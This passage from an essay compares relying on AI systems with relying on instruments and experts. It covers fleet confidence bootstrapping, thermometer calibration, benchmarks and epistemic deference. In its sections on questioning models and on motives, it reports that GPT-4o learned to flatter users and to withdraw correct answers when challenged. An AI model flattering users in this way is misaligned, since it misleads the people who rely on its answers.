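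*Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes the same point about scientific estimates of rare disasters, arguing that such an estimate gives the risk only if its main argument is correct. The total risk also depends on how dangerous the activity would be if that argument were wrong. This answers the objection that the reasoning would prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless, but there is no reason to think it would be dangerous.

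Another objection is that the reasoning about doubt might itself be wrong. Suppose the passenger thinks there is a 90% chance that she should accept the makers' figure. The remaining 10% still leaves her with a risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is ten times lower than before but 1,000 times higher than the makers claimed.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the right percentages. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call for studies of how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses a method in which developers list their remaining doubts about an AI system and decide whether these are small enough to release it. The method can also produce an overall probability, but its inventors say this number means little in absolute terms and is useful only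 for comparisons. The airliner calculation also seems most useful for comparisons. It shows that better evidence for the safety claim would protect a passenger more than a more ambitious claim would, although it can't establish her exact risk.

### Starting small

If confidence is low at first and grows with use, it makes sense to begin with a few machines and add more as they prove safe. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call this confidence bootstrapping and calculate how fast a fleet can grow. The operator chooses a required confidence, such as 95%, that the fleet will have no accident. The prior θ and the clean record then determine how much further use meets that requirement, an amount called the confidence horizon.

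The horizon is a multiple, k, of past use. For 95% confidence, a prior of θ = 0.5 allows a horizon of only a fifth of past use. A prior of 0.82 allows a horizon equal to past use, and 0.92 allows one five times as long. For a horizon of 100 times past use, the operator needs a prior of about 0.95, so almost all of the required confidence must come from the engineers.

For example, five vehicles at a restricted site such as a mine run for 24 months without an accident, a total of 120 vehicle-months. With θ = 0.92, the operator can be 95% confident that the next 600 vehicle-months will also be free of accidents, which is another ten years for the same five vehicles. But if ten new vehicles start work every month, the fleet will use up the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the period covered by the 95% confidence never falls below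 about 15 months.

In both cases the horizon lengthens again as safe use accumulates. Suppose a fleet starts from nothing and grows at a constant rate, so that its total use is proportional to the square of the time elapsed. The past and future periods together must then contain k + 1 times as much use as the past period alone, which gives

future time = (√(k + 1) − 1) × past time

With k = 5, one safe year supports almost another year and a half, as long as the rate of production is constant. A sudden expansion of production shortens the horizon. In another example, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 when production quadruples after five years.

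The second main example is a test fleet on public roads. The developer cannot credibly claim that the cars have no faults, but it is 80% confident that they will have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. It requires 90% confidence that each extension of the test will be free of accidents, so k is 3. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine, for a total of 13 vehicle-months. If there are no accidents, the fleet can run for 39 more vehicle-months, or just over four months with nine cars. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, treating the cars as fault-free is a fair approximation for the first 100 vehicle-months.

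The first month is an exception to the 90% requirement, because the first step always has to rely on an assurance. With no record yet, the developer has only the 80% prior, so the worst-case chance of an accident is about 20%. That chance stays at about 20% over the whole test, rather than rising by another 10% with each later stage, because most of the doubt at every stage is the same doubt about whether the developer's claim is true.

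### Conditions for growing safely

Like any prediction from a record, the calculation works only if the past represents the future, which is hard to ensure with a small fleet. A summer test provides little evidence about winter driving, and one car cannot sample all the regions where a large fleet will drive. Updates also make the record less informative, unless there is good evidence that they did not make the vehicles worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have extended earlier results for such cases, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

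Bishop and colleagues think these conditions may hold throughout the life of a mining truck. They expect the method to be useful on public roads mainly in the early stages, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have an accident, after which the simple method gives the operator no confidence. Once there have been many accidents, ordinary statistics can show whether the rate is acceptable, but this is harder to judge after only one or two. The 2025 result for records with failures helps in that period, but only if the assessor can defend probabilities for three ranges of failure rates.

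Developers usually expand driverless services by entering new places as well as adding cars. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) describes a first stage in which cars drive in a small area, often with a safety driver or remote help, and a later stage in which they carry paying passengers over a wider area. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026), Waymo had opened its service to the public in 10 American cities by early 2026. The streets and weather of a new city may expose faults that the earlier cities did not.

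An average over all sites can hide such a problem. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example of three sites with success rates of 88%, 86% and 72%. If all three are used equally, the fleet's average is 82%, but people at the third site face about twice as many failures as people at either of the other two. The report recommends publishing each site's rate along with the average.

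### Who bears the early risk

The first users of a new machine face the highest risk per use, and later users benefit from the evidence of those first uses. In the airliner example, the worst-case risk on the first flight is about 13 times the risk after 500 safe flights. Test pilots making those 500 flights would know about the extra risk and be paid to take it, while passengers who bought tickets for them would probably take it without knowing.

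Driverless cars also endanger people who never agreed to use them, such as pedestrians. A safety driver can reduce this danger during the early stages, but the record then measures the safety of the car and driver together, not of the car alone. If the cars are safer than human drivers, expanding their use slowly also puts people at risk, because more of them remain exposed to human drivers in the meantime.

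The choice of target also affects whose interests count. Bishop and colleagues note that a public authority may want high confidence that there will be no accident at all. A manufacturer may want the same if it fears that one early crash will put buyers off. A company that expects to pay compensation for each accident may care more about the number of accidents. None of these targets limits the risk to any particular person. A fleet could have a 95% chance of avoiding accidents for a year while most of the remaining danger falls on one neighbourhood, so residents there would have reason to ask for a separate limit on their local risk.

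## How reliance on machines compares with reliance on instruments

Few people who take a child's temperature know how often the thermometer has been wrong or who has vouched for it, yet it is reasonable for them to rely on it. Scientists established that thermometers, telescopes and microscopes were reliable before anyone fully understood them. Some of their methods also work for opaque software, but others depend on physical features that software lacks.

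### Galileo's telescope

In a letter of 1609, quoted in the University of Oxford's *The uses of the telescope, 1609-10*, Galileo recommended his telescope for spotting enemy ships two hours before the naked eye could. Anyone could check this by waiting for the ships to come closer, but nobody could travel to Jupiter to check the moons he reported in March 1610. The astronomer Antonio Magini and his assistant Martin Horky thought the moons were an optical illusion, according to Museo Galileo's *Martin Horky*, although Horky had attended a demonstration of the telescope. *Reading through Galileo's telescope* (2009) describes a similar reaction near Rome in 1611. Through the telescope, Julius Caesar Lagalla could read an inscription on the Lateran palace, including the full stops, from at least two miles away, but he disputed what it showed on the Moon.

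Philip Kitcher's *Real Realism* defends the step from trusting a telescope's view of a palace to trusting its view of the Moon, which Kitcher calls the Galilean strategy. Magnus (2003) explains in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy* that it has two premises. The first is that the telescope is accurate wherever people can check it, up to the limit of what the sharpest eyes can see. The second is that the reasons for expecting it to fail beyond that limit are mistaken. One such reason was the belief that the heavens were unchanging and unlike the Earth, which Galileo challenged by recording changes in them.

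Magnus thinks the argument also needs a positive reason to expect success beyond the limit. For a telescope, one reason is that the tube, the glass and the way they are used stay the same. Confirmation by other observers also helped. In *Replication or Monopoly?*, Biagioli notes that those who confirmed Jupiter's moons by the end of 1610 did so without Galileo's direct help, and that his claims were generally accepted within nine months. Galileo had promised a book explaining how the telescope worked but never published it.

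### A thermometer with nothing to check it against

Early makers of thermometers had no independent way to find out the temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A thermometer shows something visible, such as the height *Y* of a column of mercury, and the user infers the temperature *X* from it by a rule, *X* = *f*(*Y*). To test the rule, the user would already have to know *X*.

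The choice of liquid made a large difference to a thermometer's reading. NYU's lecture slides on the book *Inventing Temperature* compare thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26. Even the boiling point was uncertain. As Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Steam at a specified pressure proved to be a steadier reference.

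De Luc also tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. On a scale from 0 to 80, the mixture should be at 40. Mercury came closest, at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7. But the test assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could check it without a thermometer they already trusted.

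In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, as they must if that type is accurate. Mercury thermometers failed. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made with ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3°C. The test relied on the principle that a thing has only one temperature at a time, and it needed no theory of heat.

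Agreement of this kind can rule out a bad type of thermometer, but it can't prove that a good one is correct. Chang argues that scientists adopted the best standard they had, used it to make better instruments, and then corrected the standard. The improvements justified the process, even though its starting point was uncertain.

Copies of a computer program pass Regnault's test too easily. A thousand copies of a scan program, given the same image and settings, will normally give the same answer, whether it is right or wrong.

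### Agreement between unrelated instruments

Agreement between instruments is much stronger evidence when they work on different principles. Ian Hacking's 1983 book chapter *Microscopes* gives the example of small dots in electron microscope images of blood platelets, which might have been real structures or artefacts produced by the microscope. To find out, biologists fixed slices of platelets to a tiny metal grid with lettered squares, so that they could find the same spot again. They photographed the slices with an electron microscope and then, after staining, with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light that the specimen gives off. The dots were in exactly the same places. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that they were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes of examining the pictures.

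Suppose a square has 100 places where a dot could appear, and the picture from each microscope shows five dots. Five dots can be arranged in about 75 million ways, so if each microscope had scattered its own artefacts at random, the chance of a perfect match would be about 1 in 75 million. The match is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but it does not rule out every error. Both pictures came from the same slices, so any damage from the slicing would have appeared in both.

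The grid supports a similar argument. Its makers draw it in ink at a readable size, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Almost any kind of microscope then shows the letters they drew.

Hacking argues that people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one. Physicists first thought that a field emission microscope showed something like the shadows of molecules. They later decided that diffraction, the bending of waves around obstacles, produced the images, but they went on believing what they saw. Hacking also thinks the anatomist Xavier Bichat was sensible to ban microscopes from his laboratory in 1800, because the microscopes of the time showed mostly artefacts.

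Agreement between two programs that read medical scans adds little evidence if both learned from the same labelled images, just as endorsements add little if they come from people who share a source. A biopsy that agrees with a program adds more, because it examines the tissue rather than the image.

### A worked calibration

Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with known standards and then correcting or bounding the difference. Regnault's measurements of the crystal-glass mercury thermometer can serve as an example, with the air thermometer as the standard.

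| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury reading (°C) | Error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 201.25 | +1.25 |
| 250 | 253.00 | +3.00 |
| 300 | 305.72 | +5.72 |
| 350 | 360.50 | +10.50 |

Suppose the mercury thermometer reads 280°C. That is 51% of the way from 253.00 to 305.72, so a straight line between those two points gives an error of 3.00 + 0.51 × 2.72, or about 4.4. The corrected temperature is 275.6°C.

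The error may not follow a straight line between the tested points. Leaving out the test at 300 shows how much this matters. A straight line from 250 to 350 then predicts an error of 6.75 at 300, which is 1.03 too high. On a smooth curve, halving the gap between tested points cuts the largest miss to about a quarter, so with the test at 300 included the miss should be no more than about 0.26. Disagreement among air thermometers adds 0.3, and reading the scale adds 0.1. The result is 275.6°C, give or take about 0.7.

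The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's reading, such as 280, from the measurement result, which is a claim about the object and usually comes with an estimate of uncertainty. The result depends on assumptions about the instrument, the surroundings and the calibration. A language model's answer is more like a bare reading, since it usually comes without a tested error bound.

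### The chain back to a national standard

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each maker of thermometers kept his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another", so someone who used one maker's thermometers could learn very little from a reading taken with another's. The modern remedy is traceability, an unbroken chain of comparisons from an instrument to a primary standard, which a national laboratory usually keeps.

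Suppose a factory compares a thermometer with its own standard, with an uncertainty of 0.05°C. It has compared that standard with a calibration laboratory's, with an uncertainty of 0.02°C, and the laboratory has compared its own with the national one, with an uncertainty of 0.005°C. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(0.05² + 0.02² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.054°C

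In a factory instrument's calibration chain, each laboratory states the uncertainty it adds, and almost all of the total comes from the factory's own comparison. If one comparison is missing or out of date, the user no longer has a bound on the total. A chain of people vouching for a machine can be much weaker, because nobody knows how much each person has exaggerated or left out.

### Goldberg on norms and maintenance

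Most people have never calibrated anything or read a calibration certificate. *Epistemically engineered environments* (Goldberg, 2017) explains how they can still be justified in believing what an instrument shows. Making and using instruments are social practices with norms. For example, an instrument should be reliable, and its users should be able to interpret its readings. Someone familiar with such practices can infer that people are probably following the norms with a particular instrument. She is entitled to expect that its design is reliable and that somebody will tell her about any innovation that affects how she should use it.

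Someone who relies on an instrument may be entitled to expect that it is maintained. Suppose a station clock stopped at ten past three yesterday, and a traveller looks at it at ten past three today. Her belief about the time is true, but only by luck. Philosophers usually treat it as a justified true belief that falls short of knowledge. Goldberg thinks whether it is justified depends on the local practice. If people are entitled to expect somebody to check station clocks, the failure to check this one defeats the traveller's justification, even though she does not know about it. If there is no such practice, her belief is justified but still falls short of knowledge.

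That is a demanding view of justification. The radiologist whose program became unreliable overnight would lose her justification too, if she was entitled to expect the supplier to test its updates. Neither she nor the traveller seems to have done anything wrong. Goldberg's account is still useful because it explains what a user depends on when she hasn't checked an instrument herself, and who has let her down if it fails.

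The account gives less support for relying on a new machine. Kitchen thermometers belong to an old practice whose norms people mostly follow, but a new kind of app may not belong to any settled practice. It is also less clear what maintenance would involve. A program used in a hospital does not wear out like a clock, but it can become unreliable when the hospital's scanners or patients change. Maintaining it means testing it again on current cases, and users often don't know whether anyone is doing so.

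Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, points to another difference. Someone who doesn't understand her thermometer can turn to people in her community who do if it seems to go wrong. There may be no such people for a program that has learned its own rules from data. This is a loss, but relying on the program can still be reasonable. Hacking supposes that nobody understood how a microscope works before Ernst Abbe explained it in 1873, yet people had already learned a good deal from microscopes by then. Understanding matters more for finding the cause of a failure and predicting where else it will occur.

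### Why a benchmark is not a calibration

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or cases with agreed answers. Like calibration, it compares a system's outputs with known standards, but it supports a weaker conclusion.

The calibration above covers a reading of 280, where nobody tested the thermometer, because mercury and glass expand smoothly as they warm. Software need not behave smoothly, as Ariane 5 showed, and even arithmetic can go wrong in isolated cases. In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor divided some pairs of numbers incorrectly because a few entries were missing from a table on the chip. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. It got the vast majority of other divisions right, and interpolating between those correct answers would not have revealed the errors.

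Programs that learn from data often respond smoothly to small changes, but we can't assume that they always will. A change too small for a person to see can switch the output from "clear" to "tumour". Magnus's reason for trusting the telescope is also weaker for these programs, because the same program can perform very different calculations on different inputs.

A benchmark score is an average over many cases, while an instrument's calibration bounds the error of each reading. If a program gets 97% of test scans right, a hospital can estimate how often the program will be wrong on similar scans. But the hospital can't tell from the score which patients will get the wrong answers, or whether the program will correctly read a scan halfway between two it got right.

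The standards for testing machines are also less reliable than those for instruments. Suppose each scan in a benchmark is labelled as showing a tumour or not, and 3% of the labels are wrong. A program that agrees with 97% of the labels might be right every time, if it disagrees only with the wrong ones, or right only 94% of the time, if it repeats all the benchmark's mistakes and adds as many of its own. Doctors can sometimes check the labels against biopsies, which is a short chain of comparisons. Many questions that people ask language models have no comparable standard for checking the answers.

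A psychological questionnaire can give repeatable results without measuring the ability named in its title, so one thing psychologists check is whether different tests of the same ability agree. Similarly, a high score on a benchmark called "medical reasoning" may show that a model is good at exam questions without showing that it can reason well about a real patient's case.

### One quantity, within a stated range

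A clinical thermometer measures one quantity, over a range printed on the scale. Outside its range, an instrument may fail visibly. Mercury, for example, freezes at about −39°C, and a mercury thermometer is then plainly useless. To measure colder things, scientists had to find other instruments and link their scales to those of the old ones. Claude Pouillet compared an air thermometer, an electrical one and several filled with alcohol, and all gave a freezing point for mercury of around −40°C.

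Grindrod treats the outputs of learning programs, such as Google Maps traffic reports, as instrument readings. He adopts the philosopher Ernest Sosa's condition that an instrument is reliable only within a field, a set of claims about which it would not easily deliver a falsehood. The field of a traffic app is fairly clear. A general-purpose language model will answer questions about tax law, rashes and medieval poetry in the same fluent prose, and may be very reliable on one and poor on another. It has no scale showing the range within which it is reliable. Some models decline questions or express doubt, but a user can treat this as the limit of that range only if someone has tested how well it matches the model's errors.

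### Automated systems that are close to instruments

A digital thermometer is still an instrument, although it contains software. Its sensor responds smoothly to heat, and the program that turns the signal into a number is simple. If the sensor sends a 12-bit signal, there are only 4,096 possible inputs, so an engineer can test every one. An engineer cannot do this for a scan program, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has more than 10^24,000 possible versions.

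Blood glucose meters and police speed guns resemble the thermometer because each measures one physical quantity that a tester can compare with a standard. Pocket calculators are slightly less similar. Their task is clearly defined and their answers are easy to check, but the Pentium fault shows that correct answers to similar calculations don't guarantee a correct answer to the next one.

A program that measures the width of a lump on a scan is fairly close to an instrument if the hospital keeps the scanner, settings and software version fixed. Technicians can check it by scanning objects of known size. A program that decides whether the lump is cancer is less like an instrument, since its answer does not vary smoothly with any one thing they can measure. A driverless car contains many instruments, such as laser sensors that technicians can test on targets at known distances, but its decision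 whether to brake for a pedestrian is not a measurement.

General-purpose language models are the least like instruments, but a user can make one more like an instrument by narrowing its job. A company might use one fixed version, with fixed instructions, only to copy the total from invoices in a standard layout. That job has a clear scope and correct answers to test against. The company still could not calculate a correction for an untested invoice, as it could for a thermometer reading, so it would have to estimate an error rate from a sample of invoices and keep checking.

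## How reliance on machines compares with reliance on experts

A patient cannot inspect her doctor's brain, and doing so would tell her little about his diagnosis. If it is still reasonable for her to defer to him, then opacity alone cannot make it unreasonable to defer to a machine. This argument from parity removes one objection to relying on opaque machines, but it doesn't support relying on any particular one. The patient has reasons to defer to her doctor, such as his training and his past diagnoses, and she needs similar reasons to defer to a machine.

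### The double-standard argument

In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system that substantially affects a person's life unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in fields such as medicine and law, even if those systems were less accurate. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, call this a double standard, because nobody demands as much of doctors or judges.

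People can give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons may not be what led to the decisions. A lender may prefer a well-dressed applicant to an unshaven one and then cite their incomes as the reason. Judges try to ignore prejudicial publicity about a case, yet research suggests that it affects them about as much as it affects jurors. Listeners are also poor judges of reasons. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person added "because I have to make copies", which explained nothing.

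Zerilli and colleagues want machines to give the kind of explanations people give one another. For example, an insurer might tell a driver that she would have paid the lowest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. She can act on that without knowing how the program works. Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They also accept that machines that could far outperform people should meet a higher standard of accuracy and fairness.

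Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues explain the double standard that Young (2022) describes. In their account, people wrongly believe that they understand how other people decide, so they are less bothered by opacity in humans than in machines.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is safer. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are much alike. AI systems differ from one another in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. A biased official will probably be biased in familiar ways, while a program might discriminate in a way nobody has thought to check for, and a plausible explanation in its output might hide the bias. Hill would be just as wary of humans who varied and changed as much as AI systems do, so the higher standard for AI does not depend on the fact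 that it isn't human.

This seems the best reply to the double-standard argument, but it applies less to some machines than to others. Hill allows that the difference might disappear if people had watched a kind of AI for a long time and could predict it as well as they predict one another. A scan program that stays the same and does one job for years comes closer to meeting this condition than a language model that its maker updates every few months.

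Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for a different reason. Engineers can often examine and redesign an algorithm, but nobody can do the same with a brain, so people bear more responsibility for how algorithms work. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. It would not have been enough to say that the flight-control software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. The example shows that engineers and accident investigators need access to the design, but it doesn't show that passengers do, so it is compatible with much of what Zerilli and colleagues say about explanations for ordinary people.

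### Answering questions

A patient can ask her doctor why he ruled out cancer, and whether he knew that her mother had it. His answer may reveal a mistake or a missing fact, so the chance to question him makes the final diagnosis more reliable. Karnatak and colleagues hold that reliance on generative AI is warranted only if people can similarly inspect and contest the basis of an output. A patient cannot question a program that prints only "clear", but a language model will answer as many questions as she likes.

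A language model's answers about medicine are easier to check than its answers about itself. A user can look up a clinical trial that the model cites, but has nothing to compare with its description of how it reached a conclusion. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) studied models' statements about their own minds and found that denials of being conscious were almost absent from the text that models first learned from, but common in a small set of example dialogues that developers used later. Consciousness is a special topic, but the finding shows that a model's statement about itself may come from its training examples and not from any access to its own workings. People also misdescribe how they reached their decisions, so a human expert has at most a partial advantage here.

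Challenging an answer helps only if wrong answers are more likely to change than right ones. Suppose a model's first answers are right 90% of the time, and when a user objects, it withdraws 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Then 97% of the answers it keeps are right, but so are 69% of the answers it withdraws, so a user who accepts every retraction mostly gives up correct answers. If a model has learned to please its users, as GPT-4o had in April 2025, it may withdraw right and wrong answers equally often, in which case users can't learn whether an answer is right by objecting to it.

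### Knowing when to stop

A good doctor refers patients whose cases he can't judge, which makes the diagnoses he does give more reliable even though he knows no more medicine. Suppose he is right about 99% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and one case in ten is unfamiliar. If he diagnoses everyone, he is wrong 4.9% of the time. If he refers four out of five unfamiliar cases to a specialist, he is wrong in only 1.8% of the cases he keeps.

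Experts sometimes make judgments on subjects outside their expertise, a problem called epistemic trespassing. Like experts, language models can express doubt or decline to answer, but this helps users only if the models do it more often when their answers would have been wrong. Developers can measure whether they do, and the result may vary by subject.

### Motives, reputation and responsibility

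A surgeon may recommend an operation because he earns money from it. A program that reads scans has no such motive, and Zerilli and colleagues argue that the threat of dismissal or fines only brings people up to a standard that machines already meet. But the people who make machines do have motives. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) gives the example of a recorded message that tells a caller she is third in the queue. The designers may have chosen that number because they think it will keep her on the line. Carmakers likewise set speedometers to show more than the true speed, for safety and liability reasons.

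A user of a language model has reason to ask what its training rewarded as well as what its maker wants, because training can have side effects the maker did not intend, as it did with the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Reputation also gives her less protection than it does with a specialist. A heart surgeon who is often wrong about hearts will lose business, but the maker of a general-purpose model may lose few customers if the model is often wrong about one rare disease.

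Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a regulator can stop him from practising. These threats make his diagnoses more reliable only if they make him more careful. A lawsuit can also determine who pays for the harm, which matters a great deal to an injured patient. A language model can neither pay damages nor lose a licence. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of a person who testifies, but that its output can be reviewed and corrected when a person or institution takes it up. For example, a hospital that sends out a program's result in a signed letter can accept responsibility for it. This doesn't make the program more accurate, but it gives the hospital more reason to check the result.

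### Errors that people can anticipate

Freiman and Miller point out that computers make different mistakes from people, and that a small error in the input can cause a large one in the output. A nurse who reads that a patient weighs 700 kg will suspect a typing error, while a simple dosing program may calculate ten times the correct dose. A language model may well notice the typing error, but it can fail in ways that would be odd in a doctor. For example, research from 2023 found that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions could change a model's answer.

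Unfamiliar errors are harder to catch. Suppose a doctor and a program are each wrong 2% of the time, and other staff catch three-quarters of the doctor's errors but only a quarter of the program's, which are less familiar to them. Then 0.5% of the doctor's patients and 1.5% of the program's get a wrong result. To match the doctor's 0.5%, the program would need an error rate of about 0.67% before staff check its work.

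A program that makes unusual errors may be a poor replacement for a doctor but a good second reader, because it may catch tumours the doctor misses. If each misses 10% of tumours and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they miss the same tumours, the second reading finds no additional ones.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer a similar objection by saying that the comparison with experts was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They add that something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. For a patient, a program's lack of understanding matters mainly if it makes the program fail on cases unlike those in its tests.

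### Testimony and instrument readings

A patient may believe that her scan is clear because her doctor told her so, and that her temperature is 38.2°C because a thermometer shows it. Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor's testimony and the thermometer's reading give her the same kind of reason for belief. A language model is hard to classify because it is a machine but answers in sentences, as a doctor does.

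Ernest Sosa argued in 2006 that knowledge from instruments and knowledge from other people's testimony both depend on reliability. He treats language as an instrument for finding out what other people think. A driver can gain knowledge from a GPS device without understanding how it works, and her grounds for relying on it grow stronger as it continues to be right. On this view, a language model raises no new problem in principle, because the user only has to ask how reliable it is.

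Freiman and Miller object that people say many false things, so testimony in general is not reliable enough to give knowledge. Sosa could reply that a competent doctor's testimony about scans is reliable, even if people say many false things about other subjects. But then the hearer has to decide which class of statements to judge the doctor's statement by, which is the reference class problem again. Freiman and Miller also object that no instrument is reliable by itself. Even the world's standard time comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, which people recalibrate if they drift too far apart.

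Stephen Wright thinks reliability can't be the whole explanation. Speakers, unlike instruments, know things, so people can coherently take attitudes towards a speaker that would make no sense towards an instrument. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) describes how people check whether a thermometer is calibrated, not whether it is honest, but challenge a human informant and treat a retraction as meaningful.

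Suppose a traveller can ask a railway employee or look at a screen, and each gives the right platform 98 times in 100. If the employee deliberately misled her, she could resent it, while resenting the screen would be odd. But before the train arrives, she has equally good reason to go to platform 4 whether the employee or the screen directs her there. The difference Wright describes seems to concern what speakers owe their hearers more than how likely the hearer is to be right.

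According to Goldberg, relying on a speaker differs from relying on an instrument in how we assess the resulting belief. The reliability of a hearer's belief depends partly on the speaker's own thinking, an idea Gerken calls the extendedness hypothesis in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*. Suppose two patients have equally good reasons to trust their doctors. Both doctors correctly say the scans are clear, but one studied the scan and the other guessed. On this view, the belief of the patient whose doctor guessed is worse supported, although she did nothing wrong. With an instrument, only the user's own grounds count, such as its track record or what she knows about its maker.

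*Epistemically engineered environments* partly closes this gap by allowing that users can depend on makers to follow the norms of their trade. But a thermometer's maker vouches only for the instrument in general. Nobody vouches for the particular reading of 38.2°C, whereas a person who says that the clinic is open vouches for that claim. Freiman and Miller reply that some human speakers don't vouch for their claims either. In their example, a constable asks how his wife is, and the question and answer pass through a paperboy and two neighbours, who are responsible only for repeating the words correctly.

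Billy Wheeler also objects that a speaker's bad conduct need not make the hearer's belief unjustified. Wheeler compares the hearer to someone who buys a stolen diamond. The buyer may break a rule, but not the one the thief broke, and a buyer who was deceived may break none. This objection is persuasive if justification depends on whether the hearer behaved reasonably, but less so if it depends on the reliability of the whole process, as Goldberg holds.

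Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, concludes that beliefs from conversational AI are neither instrument-based nor testimony-based. Accounts of instruments cover reading signs, such as a fuel gauge, but not the content of sentences. Accounts of testimony usually assume a speaker who has intentions, is responsible for what they say and can be an object of trust. Freiman also rejects the idea that a model passes on the testimony of everyone whose writing it learned from, because those people did not intend to tell its users anything. Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based belief, in which the source is not human but the content is in ordinary language.

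Christopher Green argued that there is no reason to classify a belief from a machine differently from one from a person if both have the same content and support, use the same abilities and feel the same to the hearer. A separate category is still useful because it prompts people to examine both what a model said and how its makers built it. But to decide when to believe the model, they still need evidence that it is reliable on the subject they asked about.

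### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

An epistemic authority is a source much better placed than the user to find out the truth about a subject. Philosophers have proposed two rules for responding to one. Under preemption, the user replaces her own reasons with the authority's view. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces preemption to Linda Zagzebski, who took the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Under the total evidence view, the user adds the authority's view to her own reasons and weighs them together. Both rules concern belief, but *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* notes that people can also rely on experts without believing them on their authority, as when someone takes a prescribed drug as a precaution.

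Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a tumour. A program reads their scans correctly 95% of the time and the doctor does so 70% of the time, whether or not there is a tumour, and their errors are independent. The program reports "clear", but the doctor thinks he sees a tumour. If he replaces his view with the program's, he puts the chance of a tumour at 5%. If he adds the two together, it is

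(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.11

Under both rules he should think the patient is probably healthy. But if the hospital orders a biopsy whenever the chance of a tumour is above 10%, she will get one only under the second rule.

The main argument for replacement is that mixing in a weaker judge's opinion lowers accuracy. In this example, the doctor and the program disagree about 32% of scans. If he followed his own view in a random half of those cases, his accuracy would be 82.5%, compared with 95% if he always followed the program. But that loss comes from giving his opinion too much weight. If he combines the two opinions correctly, as in the calculation above, he never reverses the program's verdict and is only less confident in it when he disagrees. To do this, he has to know both error rates and how often he and the program make the same mistakes. A doctor who greatly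 overrates himself may do better to replace his view with the program's.

The two rules differ most when the user has evidence that the authority lacks. Suppose the doctor has no opinion about the image but learns that the patient is coughing blood, which in this example is ten times as common in patients with a tumour. If the program's errors are unrelated to this symptom, the chance of a tumour rises from 5% to about 34%. A doctor who had replaced all his reasons with the program's report would stay at 5%. A defender of replacement can reasonably say that the program is an authority only on images, so its report replaces only the doctor's reading of the image. But the doctor then has to combine the report with the symptom, as the other rule recommends.

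### Applying the rules to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities, because what matters is being in a better position to know, not having beliefs. Replacement then looks especially attractive, since a machine may be very accurate and does not get tired. Lange rejects it for three reasons:

- Users may assume that a program with an excellent record has already considered everything they know.
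- A system that also influences what people see may hide the evidence that would correct it.
- A program may give a verdict without reasons, so a doctor who drops his own reasons is left with no understanding of the case.

The first two are serious risks, but they depend on how people use a system and don't show that replacement is less accurate in itself. As for the third, the doctor still has one good reason, the program's reliability, but he loses the understanding he will need if the program fails.

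Lange proposes that users defer by default but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the field in which somebody has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or artificial authority disagrees.
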